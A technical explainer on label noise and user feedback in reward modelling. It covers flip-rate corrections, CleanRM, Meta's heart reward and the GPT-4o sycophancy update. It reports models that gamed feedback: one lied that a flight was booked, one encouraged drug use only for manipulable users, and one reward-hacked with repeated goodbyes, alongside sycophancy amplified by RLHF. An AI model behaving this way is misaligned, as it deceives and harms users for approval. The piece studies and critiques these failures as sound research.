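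Unclear tasks cause disagreement even among careful raters. In HealthBench, the odds of raters disagreeing were 2.55 times as high when the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference (1.01 times). Better-specified questions should therefore reduce disagreement, but only slightly, since missing context explained about 3% of the variation.

Differences in strictness between physicians explained little of the variation in labels. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of it and the criterion for 15.8%, while the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. That remainder includes both firm opinions about a case and inconsistency, and separating them would require physicians to grade the same case twice. Chatbot users have no written criterion, so their strictness probably varies more.

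Much disagreement is a matter of taste. Zhang and colleagues read samples of disputed pairs and noted every likely cause. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and formatting in 20% and 32%. In one pair, which answered whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other 53, and a rater could reasonably prefer either. Unclear requests contributed to 20% and 22% of the disputes, and errors in the responses to 14% and 24%. The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of about 0.59.

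Raters also make mistakes when they can't check an answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to collect preferences, notes that its annotators were not experts in every kind of mathematics and coding problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists preferring fluent but wrong answers as a common error in preference data and recommends fact-checking and expert labels. But expertise may not be enough. Physicians in HealthBench agreed no more often on cases in their own specialty than on other cases, although Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they usually graded.

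Bad faith is harder to measure, because a rating given as a prank looks the same as a sincere one. The clearest evidence is the praise for jailbroken answers that Liu, Zhang and Choi found in chat logs. Most of that praise was probably sincere, in that the users got what they wanted, so the label is wrong only from the developer's point of view. A small group can also give most of the ratings on a narrow topic, as may happen if 1% of users want instructions for making weapons.

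Language models used as judges tend to err in one direction. Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare the MultiPref responses, with ties allowed. It picked a winner in 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed and 73.8% of the pairs on which they disagreed. When one response in a disputed pair complied with a request and the other refused, the judge preferred the complying one 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Collecting more labels averages out random errors but doesn't remove a consistent bias. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, similarly distinguishes random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn.

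### When a true label exists

For some questions, a label can be checked against the facts. The product of 17 and 23 is 391, so a thumbs-up for 390 is wrong no matter how many people give it. Similarly, code either passes its tests or fails them.

If a thumb is meant to record one person's opinion, the true label is the one that person would choose after reading the answer carefully. A misclick is therefore an error, but a label that reflects unusual taste is not. This definition assumes the person has a settled opinion, and the swapped-choice experiment casts doubt on that for some comparisons.

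If the question is whether an answer is good for people in general, there may be no single true label, only a share of people who approve. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year in which Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which includes Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963, so someone from Sabah who gives "1957" a thumbs-down has not made a mistake.

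A label can also be meaningless because the annotator was asked to pick the better response when neither choice was right. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, used a method described below to flag suspicious pairs in HH-RLHF. Many of the flagged pairs contained a harmful request and two responses that both supplied the information.

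### Two flip rates

Let p be the chance that a rater's considered judgement of a response is "up". Disagreement between people is part of p. Error has two rates, because mistakes in the two directions need not be equally common:

μ = the chance that an "up" judgement is recorded as a thumbs-down,

ν = the chance that a "down" judgement is recorded as a thumbs-up.

A recorded thumbs-up is either a correctly recorded "up" or a flipped "down", so

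observed P(up) = (1 − μ)p + ν(1 − p) = (1 − μ − ν)p + ν.

If μ and ν are the same for every response, this is a straight line in p. It slopes upwards as long as μ + ν is less than 1, so the responses keep their ranking. With μ at 0.2 and ν at 0.1, true approval rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 become 0.73, 0.52 and 0.31. The gaps shrink by 30%, so a developer needs roughly twice as many labels to detect the same difference.

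Error rates that differ between responses can reverse their ranking. Suppose answer A is long and correct, but many hurried readers who would have approved of it give up and press thumbs-down. Answer B is short and worse, but nobody who likes it presses thumbs-down, so it can end up with a higher share of thumbs-up than A.

| Answer | True p | μ | ν | Observed P(up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.50 |
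| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.64 |

Someone who knew μ and ν could correct the observed values by subtracting ν and dividing by 1 − μ − ν, which gives (0.50 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.8 for A and (0.64 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.6 for B. But the rates can't be determined from the labels alone. An observed 0.50 could come from answer A or from an answer that half of all people dislike and everyone labels correctly.

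### Correcting the loss

A reward model usually sees one label per response, so there is no observed rate to correct. The correction has to go into the loss instead. Write ℓ₁ for the ordinary loss if the label is up and ℓ₀ for the loss if it is down. The aim is to find replacements, L₁ and L₀, whose average over the possible flips equals the loss on the true label. If the true label is up, the recorded label is up with probability 1 − μ and down with probability μ. If it is down, the recorded label is up with probability ν. That gives two equations:

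(1 − μ)L₁ + μL₀ = ℓ₁,

νL₁ + (1 − ν)L₀ = ℓ₀.

To remove L₀, multiply the first equation by 1 − ν and the second by μ, then subtract. The factor left in front of L₁ is (1 − μ)(1 − ν) − μν, which simplifies to 1 − μ − ν. Removing L₁ works the same way, and the result is

L₁ = [(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν),

L₀ = [(1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁] / (1 − μ − ν).

To check this on one label, suppose the model gives a response a 0.8 chance of a thumbs-up. The ordinary losses are ℓ₁ = −ln 0.8 = 0.223 and ℓ₀ = −ln 0.2 = 1.609. With μ at 0.2 and ν at 0.1, the corrected losses are

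L₁ = (0.9 × 0.223 − 0.2 × 1.609) / 0.7 = −0.173,

L₀ = (0.8 × 1.609 − 0.1 × 0.223) / 0.7 = 1.807.

If the true label is up, the average is 0.8 × (−0.173) + 0.2 × 1.807 = 0.223, which is ℓ₁. If it is down, the average is 0.1 × (−0.173) + 0.9 × 1.807 = 1.609, which is ℓ₀.

The correction is exact on average but gives each label more influence. The difference between the two losses grows from 1.386 to 1.980, a factor of 1/0.7. As μ + ν approaches 1, this factor grows without limit, and a few labels can dominate training. Errors in the flip rates also make the correction less accurate.

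### CleanRM

The CleanRM method of Pan and colleagues estimates a separate μ and ν for every response, using a small set of labels that the developer trusts. Those labels could come from an expert audit or from several people rating the same response.

A small network first estimates the two rates for each response. The method uses these rates to turn each noisy label r, which is 0 or 1, into a corrected label, (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν), that estimates the true one. It then compares the corrected labels with the trusted labels by optimal transport, which matches one collection of items to another with the smallest total mismatch. The mismatch between two responses is small if their texts are similar and their labels agree. Training adjusts the estimated rates to reduce the total mismatch, which pushes the corrected labels towards the trusted labels of similar responses. The reward model then trains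 on the noisy data with the corrected loss.

Pan and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. They binarised the grades for helpfulness, overall quality and severity of harm, treated the results as correct, and kept 5% of the training labels as the trusted set. They flipped some of the rest by simulation. A reward model trained on the correct labels estimated each response's chance of a positive label, and that estimate determined how likely its label was to flip. The test labels stayed as they were. The table shows R²:

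| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss, one flip rate for everything | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef, the strongest rival | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

On HelpSteer, the uncorrected model did worse than always guessing the average. Correcting with a single flip rate accounted for slightly more than half of CleanRM's gain there. On the other two datasets, most of the gain came from letting the rates vary between responses, as the simulated flips do. CleanRM did not have the lowest average absolute error on any of the three datasets, but a model can lower that error by rounding its predictions to 0 or 1. More seriously, there is no comparison with a model trained only on the trusted 5%, so it is unclear how much the noisy labels contributed.

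Pan and colleagues then used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two chatbots with GRPO for 20 steps. Another language model judged whether the chatbots' responses to three sets of harmful prompts were safe:

| Chatbot and test | No correction | TrainRef | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HarmBench | 0.665 | 0.749 | 0.794 |
| Qwen3-8B, FFT | 0.287 | 0.443 | 0.515 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAN | 0.595 | 0.678 | 0.750 |
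| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 0.522 | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FFT | 0.399 | 0.559 | 0.582 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DAN | 0.463 | 0.540 | 0.575 |

The improvements are large and consistent. But the judge's instructions counted refusals as safe, so a chatbot that refused every request would have scored 1. The tests don't show whether the better scores came with more refusals of harmless requests.

### Doing without trusted labels

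*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, SelectiveRM, that needs no trusted labels. It also matches items by optimal transport, but it compares each recorded label with the reward model's predictions for similar responses and can leave the labels that fit worst unmatched. Suppose nine of ten similar answers about ibuprofen have a thumbs-up and one has a thumbs-down. The model will predict approval for all ten, so the thumbs-down fits poorly and training ignores it. A program called Cleanlab first estimates what share of the labels is wrong, and SelectiveRM leaves out that share.

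With 20% of the labels flipped in each direction, SelectiveRM raised R² from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. It improved chatbots less than CleanRM did, raising Qwen2.5-7B's HarmBench score from 0.727 to 0.745 and Llama 2 7B's from 0.953 to 0.965. In the CleanRM experiments, which included SelectiveRM, the trusted labels raised R² by a further 0.025 to 0.057.

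Cleanlab's estimates of label errors in public datasets are hard to trust. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, another collection of human comparisons. Guessing at random between two responses is wrong half the time, so the 48% figure may mean only that the program could not predict the labels.

Fujisawa and colleagues estimate that about 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. They changed DPO's loss so that a pair loses its influence when the model gives the recorded preference a very low probability, then used the trained model to estimate the share of wrong labels. Their own tests suggest that these estimates can be inaccurate. When they flipped 40% of the labels in a set of film-review texts, the method's default setting gave an estimate of 24%, and other settings gave estimates from 25% to 44%. Removing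 the flagged HH-RLHF pairs improved the results of every training method they tried, as judged by GPT-4. The improvement may have come from removing errors or from removing preferences that differ from GPT-4's judgments.

### What simulated errors leave out

Researchers who inject noise have a record of which labels they flipped, and no such record exists for real thumbs data. But the original labels they treat as correct are ordinary judgments, made by a single annotator in HelpSteer and by GPT-4 in UltraFeedback. The simulated flips also follow a pattern that a reward model produced, which may be easier for a similar network to learn than the habits of real users.

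Simulated errors are usually a minority among similar responses, which lets SelectiveRM find them, but real errors can be the majority. Suppose a fluent answer gives the wrong dose of a drug, 80% of raters approve of it, and the 20% who know the right dose press thumbs-down. SelectiveRM would tend to discard the thumbs-downs. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on correct labels being more consistent than wrong ones, and that errors that imitate a systematic pattern could defeat it. CleanRM could handle this example if its trusted labels came from people who know the right dose, so choosing those experts matters more than the mathematics.

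The simulations also label every response, without accounting for the answers that came before it. A real user may press thumbs-down on three answers in a row out of annoyance with the first. None of these experiments shows how often real users flip their labels or on which answers. A developer could find out only by asking some users to rate the same answers again.

### When disagreement counts as noise

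Some researchers object to cleaning labels at all, because treating disagreement as noise erases minority views. The objection applies to an example in CleanRM, where two responses to someone in difficulty are both appropriate, one offering practical help and the other empathy. Pan and colleagues suppose that the "true preference" favours practical help, so annotators who value empathy more count as a source of noise. If 30% of people sincerely dislike an answer and a method discards their labels, the reward model will predict almost universal approval.

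Chua and colleagues tried to measure what gets lost by asking 20 Malaysian participants to mark responses to questions about local life as acceptable or not acceptable. Three participants judged the same three responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by a majority. A system that keeps only the most accepted response would discard the others.

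That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. Random acceptance at that rate would still have given about 80% of the prompts two or more responses with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, since some give coherent local and cultural grounds for accepting responses that a single-winner rule would discard. The loss also comes from choosing one winner per prompt. A reward model trained on the separate yes-or-no labels could give both "1957" and "1963" a high score.

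One reply to the objection is to train reward models to predict the spread of opinion as well as its average. Zhang and colleagues did this in two ways. One model predicts a mean and a variance for each response and learns from every annotator's verdict instead of the majority's. The other predicts how likely each grade from 1 to 5 is, and treats a response as divisive if 1 and 5 are both likely. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also predicts a mean and a spread, using four datasets with several annotations for each comparison.

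The table compares these models with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes. The AUROC measures how well a model tells pairs with strongly opposed preferences from pairs on which people agree, and 0.5 is chance:

| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority votes | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
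| Mean and variance | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Chance of each grade | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

Predicting the spread reduced accuracy little or not at all. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model couldn't identify disputed pairs, even when trained on every individual verdict (AUROCs of 0.438 and 0.489). But even an AUROC of 0.648 is too low to rely on for any single response. The scores were more useful for finding extreme cases. Zhang and colleagues used the grade-based model to pick out the most divisive 5% of prompts in WildBench, then read them. They found that 42% involved a choice between complying and refusing, and 16% involved an unclear request.

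Taste and unclear requests contribute to more disputed labels than errors do, so many disputed labels should be left as they are. But some labels are plainly wrong, and a fluent false answer is still false even if many people like it. A developer can fix errors without erasing real disagreement by correcting a label only on evidence other than its being unusual, such as a failed test, an expert's check or the same person's second rating.

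Thumbs reveal less about disagreement than grades do. If each person gives one thumb, the labels show only the share of people who approve. When half of a response's thumbs are up, everyone may find it borderline and choose almost at random, or half may love it and half may hate it. Grades from 1 to 5 would distinguish the two cases, since the first would produce a cluster of 3s and the second a mixture of 1s and 5s. To distinguish them with thumbs, the same people would have to rate the response more than once.

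## When people approve of what does not help them

Someone who has taken ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets for years asks a chatbot to confirm that this is fine. Answer A explains the risk and suggests asking a pharmacist. Answer B says the combination is fine for most people. The person is relieved to read B, so they give it a sincere thumbs-up. The label correctly records their approval, but A would have helped them more.

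When people approve of a response that doesn't help them, correcting for flipped labels can't fix the problem, because they pressed the button they meant to press. Collecting more labels doesn't help either. If response A is more helpful than response B, but 60% of people approve of A and 85% approve of B, more labels only make the developer more confident that B is better.

If people approve of an answer because it agrees with them or flatters them, training on that approval produces sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. People may also approve of an answer because it saves them effort or because they can't see what is wrong with it.

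### How far approval and benefit come apart

*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Microsoft Research experiment that measured approval and benefit in the same people. Each of the 297 participants wrote two professional briefs with a chatbot, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid working. For the first brief, about half of them, chosen at random, used a version that asked them questions before it drafted anything, such as who the reader was, what the brief should achieve and how to structure the argument. The others wrote the first brief without these questions, and everyone wrote the second without them.

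The questions improved the briefs. After the researchers removed the formatting, a language model graded each brief from 1 to 4 on seven qualities. The group with the questions scored 0.09 points higher on average, and the raw gap was 0.29 standard deviations. On the second brief, the gap was still 0.21 standard deviations. Yet people who used the questions rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale. They also felt less in control and reported a heavier workload (4.7 out of 10, compared with 4.0).

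The grader agreed only moderately with human raters, but the human raters, who read a sample of 107 briefs with the formatting left in, found a larger advantage for the questions. The low helpfulness ratings weren't necessarily a mistake. The first brief took 28 minutes with the questions and 16 without, and someone could reasonably decide that a small improvement wasn't worth the extra time. But participants couldn't judge this properly, because they gave these ratings after the first brief, when they had used only one version and couldn't know how the brief would have turned out with the other. Kewenig and colleagues used questionnaires, but people who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down have the same problem.

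Correcting people also lowers their approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be gently supportive, and one to agree with the user even if that made it less accurate. The fourth had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the one with no special instructions 59.6%, and the one told to agree 8.7%.

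About 400 people then each used one of the four versions, half to discuss policy questions and half to get comments on emails they had written. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly between versions, though with about 50 people per version the study could have missed small differences.

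Neither agreeable version got significantly more approval than the ordinary one. On this evidence, training on approval would discourage correction more than it would encourage flattery. But the ordinary version already matched users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test, so there may have been little approval left to gain.

*Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) comes closer to comparing thumbs-up ratings with a benefit to the user. Participants did gratitude writing with an AI assistant and could "like" its suggestions. In the group whose assistant offered prompts for reflection, people with higher like rates reported a better experience (rank correlation 0.33), but their like rates did not correlate with short-term changes in well-being. The p-value implies that this group had only about 50 people, too few to rule out a modest link.

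*Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of Anthropic's Claude. The researchers flagged conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, such as those in which Claude confirmed their belief that government agents were stalking them or scripted their messages to a partner. These conversations had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. Since people choose which conversations to rate, rating habits may account for part of the difference.

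Some of these users later changed their minds. In about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". In about 50 others, people had adopted conspiracy theories and other false beliefs, and most still held them. Cases with signs of actual harm were very rare.

### How training amplifies a preference

A reward model that mildly favours agreement can produce a chatbot that agrees most of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the size of this effect in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Like DPO, their derivation starts from the ideal result of RLHF, in which training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β) and then rescales the probabilities.

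Let p be the share of the reference model's responses to a prompt that agree with the user's mistake. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing responses and m₀ its average over the rest. Then

new share − p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / [p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀].

Agreement becomes more common whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. Suppose 30% of responses agree, and every agreeing response scores 1 while every correction scores 0. With β at 1, training raises the share of agreeing responses to 54%. With β at 0.5, which allows training to move the model further, the share rises to 76%. The formula applies to any reward model, whether it was trained on thumbs or on pairwise comparisons.

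The factor p(1 − p) is small when a model rarely agrees with the mistake, so the model's behavior changes little. If only 1% of its responses agree, the same reward gap with β at 1 raises the share to 2.7%. A model that knows the right answer and sticks to it is therefore partly protected.

Comparing average rewards isn't enough to tell whether training will increase agreement, however. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses score 0 and the tenth, a particularly charming one, scores 3, while every correction scores 0.5. Corrections have the higher average, 0.5 against 0.3. With β at 10, agreement falls from 30% to 29.7%. With β at 1, it rises to 43%, because training strongly favours the few agreeing responses that score 3. With the same reward model, a short training run could therefore look safe while a longer one increases agreement.

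In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and caused behaviour to drift in every configuration they tried.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how badly training on user feedback can go wrong. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play its users and give feedback. They used KTO to train the model on the conversations with especially good and especially bad feedback, then collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process.

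Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted encouragement. It learned to say that a flight had been booked when the booking tool had failed, because the simulated user couldn't see the error and was pleased. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions, and to leave out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful.

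At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic. So Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that the model could win their approval with harmful responses. The model learned to identify these users from clues in the conversation and behaved well with everyone else.

Averaging feedback over many users does not prevent this. Suppose encouragement earns +1 from 2% of users and −1 from the other 98%. If a model encourages everyone, it averages −0.96 per user, so training would stop the behavior. But if the model can tell the two groups apart, it can encourage only the 2%, earning +1 from each of them and losing nothing with the rest.

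The feedback was simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that it doesn't represent users in general. The study shows that KTO can find and exploit such weaknesses in feedback, but it doesn't measure how common they are among real users. Within a year, Meta and OpenAI each reported a milder problem in a real product.

### Meta's hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports figures from Meta's experiment of a kind that most accounts of deployed chatbots lack. The reward came from the heart classifier described earlier, which counted unrated responses as negatives.

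Meta chose hearts over thumbs because hearts were plentiful enough, clearly positive, and more closely linked to whether new users came back. Its analysts compared new users' first-day reactions with whether they were active between days 8 and 14, adjusting for how much they used the chatbot on the first day. Users whose rate of giving hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. If 30% of new users return, an 8% increase in the odds would raise that to 31.6%.

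This is weak support for using hearts as a target. People who already like the product may both give more hearts and come back more often, and coming back doesn't show that they benefited. A 10-percentage-point difference is also very large compared with the average heart rate of 0.1%. The most successful version in Meta's experiment raised that rate by about 0.03 percentage points. Even if hearts did cause people to return, that increase would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

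Meta then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3 70B. All three used a weight of 0.7 for the helpfulness reward and 0.3 for the safety reward, and differed only in the weight on hearts. The company tested each version on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
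| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the live gains run from 0.7% to 19% for the moderate version and from 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. Meta calculated them as if every prompt were independent, but one person can send many prompts, so these intervals are probably too narrow.

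Meta describes the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those percentages mean little, because a reward model trained on pairs has no fixed zero. The score differences, 0.07 and 0.25, are more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response scoring 0.07 higher than another wins about 52% of comparisons, and one scoring 0.25 higher wins about 56%. So the aggressive version lost a noticeable but not disastrous amount of helpfulness, at least as measured by another reward model.

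Users mostly got a more cheerful chatbot. Its responses did not get longer, but they contained more exclamation marks and good wishes. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. Factual accuracy was unlikely to improve because the classifier was weak at recognising it.

The classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which live users gave hearts, but this was measured on ten models that nobody had trained directly to earn hearts, so it did not predict what happened next. A reward model can rank ordinary chatbots well and still contain errors that appear only once training starts to exploit them.

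### From a heart to "bye"

The goodbyes are the behaviour in Meta's experiment that is easiest to trace back to the labels. People often gave a heart at the end of a conversation that had gone well, when the chatbot was also likely to say goodbye. Messages containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as average to have a heart in the training data, though the goodbye itself probably didn't cause most of those hearts.

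The classifier could not detect the difference, and it gave high scores to farewells. During training, the language model wrote four responses to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. This kind of selection can quickly make a rare habit more common. If a response with "bye" always won, a single round would raise the share of such responses from 0.72% to 1 − (1 − 0.0072)⁴, or 2.8%. The aggressive version's final share was also 2.8%, but the match is a coincidence, since "bye" didn't always win and Meta ran about 10,000 steps.

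The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye in the middle of a conversation. When a user sent gibberish, it wished them well and said "bye", then did so again after each further message. This is reward hacking, because these farewells raise the score without making anyone happier.

Meta reports visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. But "bye" was almost three times as common in the moderate version as in the baseline, and responses from both versions contained about half as many follow-up questions. A drop in follow-up questions is harder to notice than repetition, and may be worse for users.

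The extra goodbyes can't explain most of the 28% live gain in the heart rate. About 2% more of the responses contained a goodbye, so even if those responses were twice as likely as average to earn a heart, the heart rate would rise by only about 2% of its old value. The rest of the gain must come from other changes, most likely the warmer tone.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI made no such controlled comparison, but many more people noticed what happened in its case. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Friday, April 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring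 the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' preference for agreeable answers had probably made the shift larger. It also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

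The thumbs signal probably contributed, but this has not been proven. OpenAI did not publish its signal weights or a version of the experiment without the thumbs signal. Meta's weights show how adding one signal can weaken another. The weight on helpfulness stayed at 0.7, but its share of the total weight fell from 70% in the baseline to 54% in the aggressive version.

OpenAI's automated tests of the updated model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt "slightly off", but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the users' reactions against the testers' doubts and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

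The trial with users couldn't have settled the question, because thumbs ratings were one of its measures. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on those ratings makes the model more flattering, and a trial that counts them will show this as an improvement.

### Why keep user feedback at all

OpenAI still describes thumbs data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A user knows whether the code ran or the answer addressed the question, which an annotator often has to guess. Meta argues more broadly that annotators follow researchers' guidelines, while real users have their own goals and values. A chatbot trained only to satisfy annotators could become very good at something its users don't want.

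Thumbs-downs can mislead too, because people sometimes give them after a justified refusal or an unwelcome correction. Meta's heart classifier sometimes penalised proper refusals, and removing unsafe examples from its training data made only a marginal difference.

Replacing users with paid annotators wouldn't remove the incentive to deceive. Williams and colleagues point out that annotators and AI judges also have limited knowledge and can approve of responses that only look good. But the model usually has no information about the individual annotator who will judge its response, so it can't tailor a deception to that person.

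Some of what users approve of also helps them. Someone who asks for support after a break-up may be better off with a warmer chatbot. Meta found that its heart reward was generally aligned with its helpfulness reward but tended to conflict with safety.

### Which remedies have evidence

The most direct evidence is for giving the approval signal a low weight, because Meta tested two weights on real users. The moderate version's gain in hearts was about a third of the aggressive version's, and its loss in helpfulness was a little over a quarter. The gain and the loss shrank by similar proportions, so a low weight limits the damage without improving the signal.

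Separate rewards for safety and helpfulness are sensible, but Meta's experiment can't show how much they help, because all three versions had them. Safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point in both versions trained on hearts. Meta suggests, but hasn't reported testing, a rule that counts hearts only when a response also has a high helpfulness score. This should allow "bye" at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

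Cleaning the training data worked less well than Williams and colleagues expected. They mixed in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the data, but the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations barely declined. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved badly. This often helped, but in the flight-booking task it led the model to replace lies about bookings with subtler attempts to talk people out of travelling, such as raising doubts about the weather.

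Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of responses that agree with the user, just large enough to stop agreement from increasing. In the earlier example, where agreeing responses score 1 and corrections score 0, a penalty of 1 would return the share of agreeing responses to 30%. The penalty is meant for agreement with false beliefs, so someone has to identify which beliefs are false. If it applied to all agreement, it would also teach the model to resist users who are right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of this problem in a different method, which suppresses users' influence by altering the model's internal activity. The model can become less reliable if it also stops responding to good reasons.

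Collecting ratings after the outcome addresses the cause more directly, since the person can then judge what happened as well as how the answer felt. *RLHS* (2025) had evaluators judge an AI consultant's advice after seeing a simulated account of its consequences. Training on these later judgements served users' interests significantly better than training on immediate ones, and satisfaction stayed high. The evidence comes from three simulated consultancy tasks and some experiments with people, not from a live product.

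A delay helps because users may get feedback in the meantime, not because time passes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted how much they relied on an assistant when they received feedback after each conversation. Without feedback, repeated use made no systematic difference. If a chatbot asked for a second thumb a week later, the most useful ratings would therefore come from people who had found out whether the advice worked. These ratings could catch the messages that users regretted in *Who's in Charge?*, but not the conspiracy theories, because most of the users involved still believed them.

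*Position* (2026) argues for going further and optimising chatbots for users' well-being. Developers would first need a way to measure well-being, and likes did not track it in the gratitude-writing study.

Tests of behaviour can catch problems that user trials miss, and OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process after the GPT-4o update. These tests detect obvious differences, such as those between Naveed and Fain's four versions. But the models that Williams and colleagues trained to manipulate people often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores didn't change. Adding safety data improved the models' scores, but they still encouraged harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations.

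Tests for sycophancy can also penalise good behaviour. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) found that, among responses to moral questions, those that scored higher for social sycophancy also showed more receptiveness. Receptiveness is a way of engaging with other people's views that improves conversations between people who disagree. For example, a chatbot can acknowledge that someone has taken ibuprofen for years without trouble and still tell them to ask a pharmacist. A test that marks down the acknowledgement would push the developer towards colder answers without making them more accurate. A better test would check whether the chatbot still gives that advice when the user plainly doesn't want to hear it.

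## Preference datasets as tests of reward models

Before using a reward model to train a chatbot, a developer can train the reward model on part of a labelled dataset, then test how often its scores for the remaining responses agree with their labels. This is far cheaper than training a chatbot and asking people what they think of it. Several groups have published test sets, called benchmarks, so that developers can compare reward models on the same questions.

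### What each measure misses

Suppose people rated two answers about recipes and two about tax, and a reward model scored them as follows:

| Answer | Thumb | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe, first answer | up | 2 |
| Recipe, second answer | down | 1 |
| Tax, first answer | up | −1 |
| Tax, second answer | down | −2 |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better answer to a prompt gets the higher score, and here it is 100%. The AUROC compares the score of every thumbs-up answer with that of every thumbs-down answer, whatever the prompt. It is 0.75 because the approved tax answer scores below the rejected recipe. If the developer treats every positive score as a predicted thumbs-up, only two of the four predictions are right, which is no better than chance.

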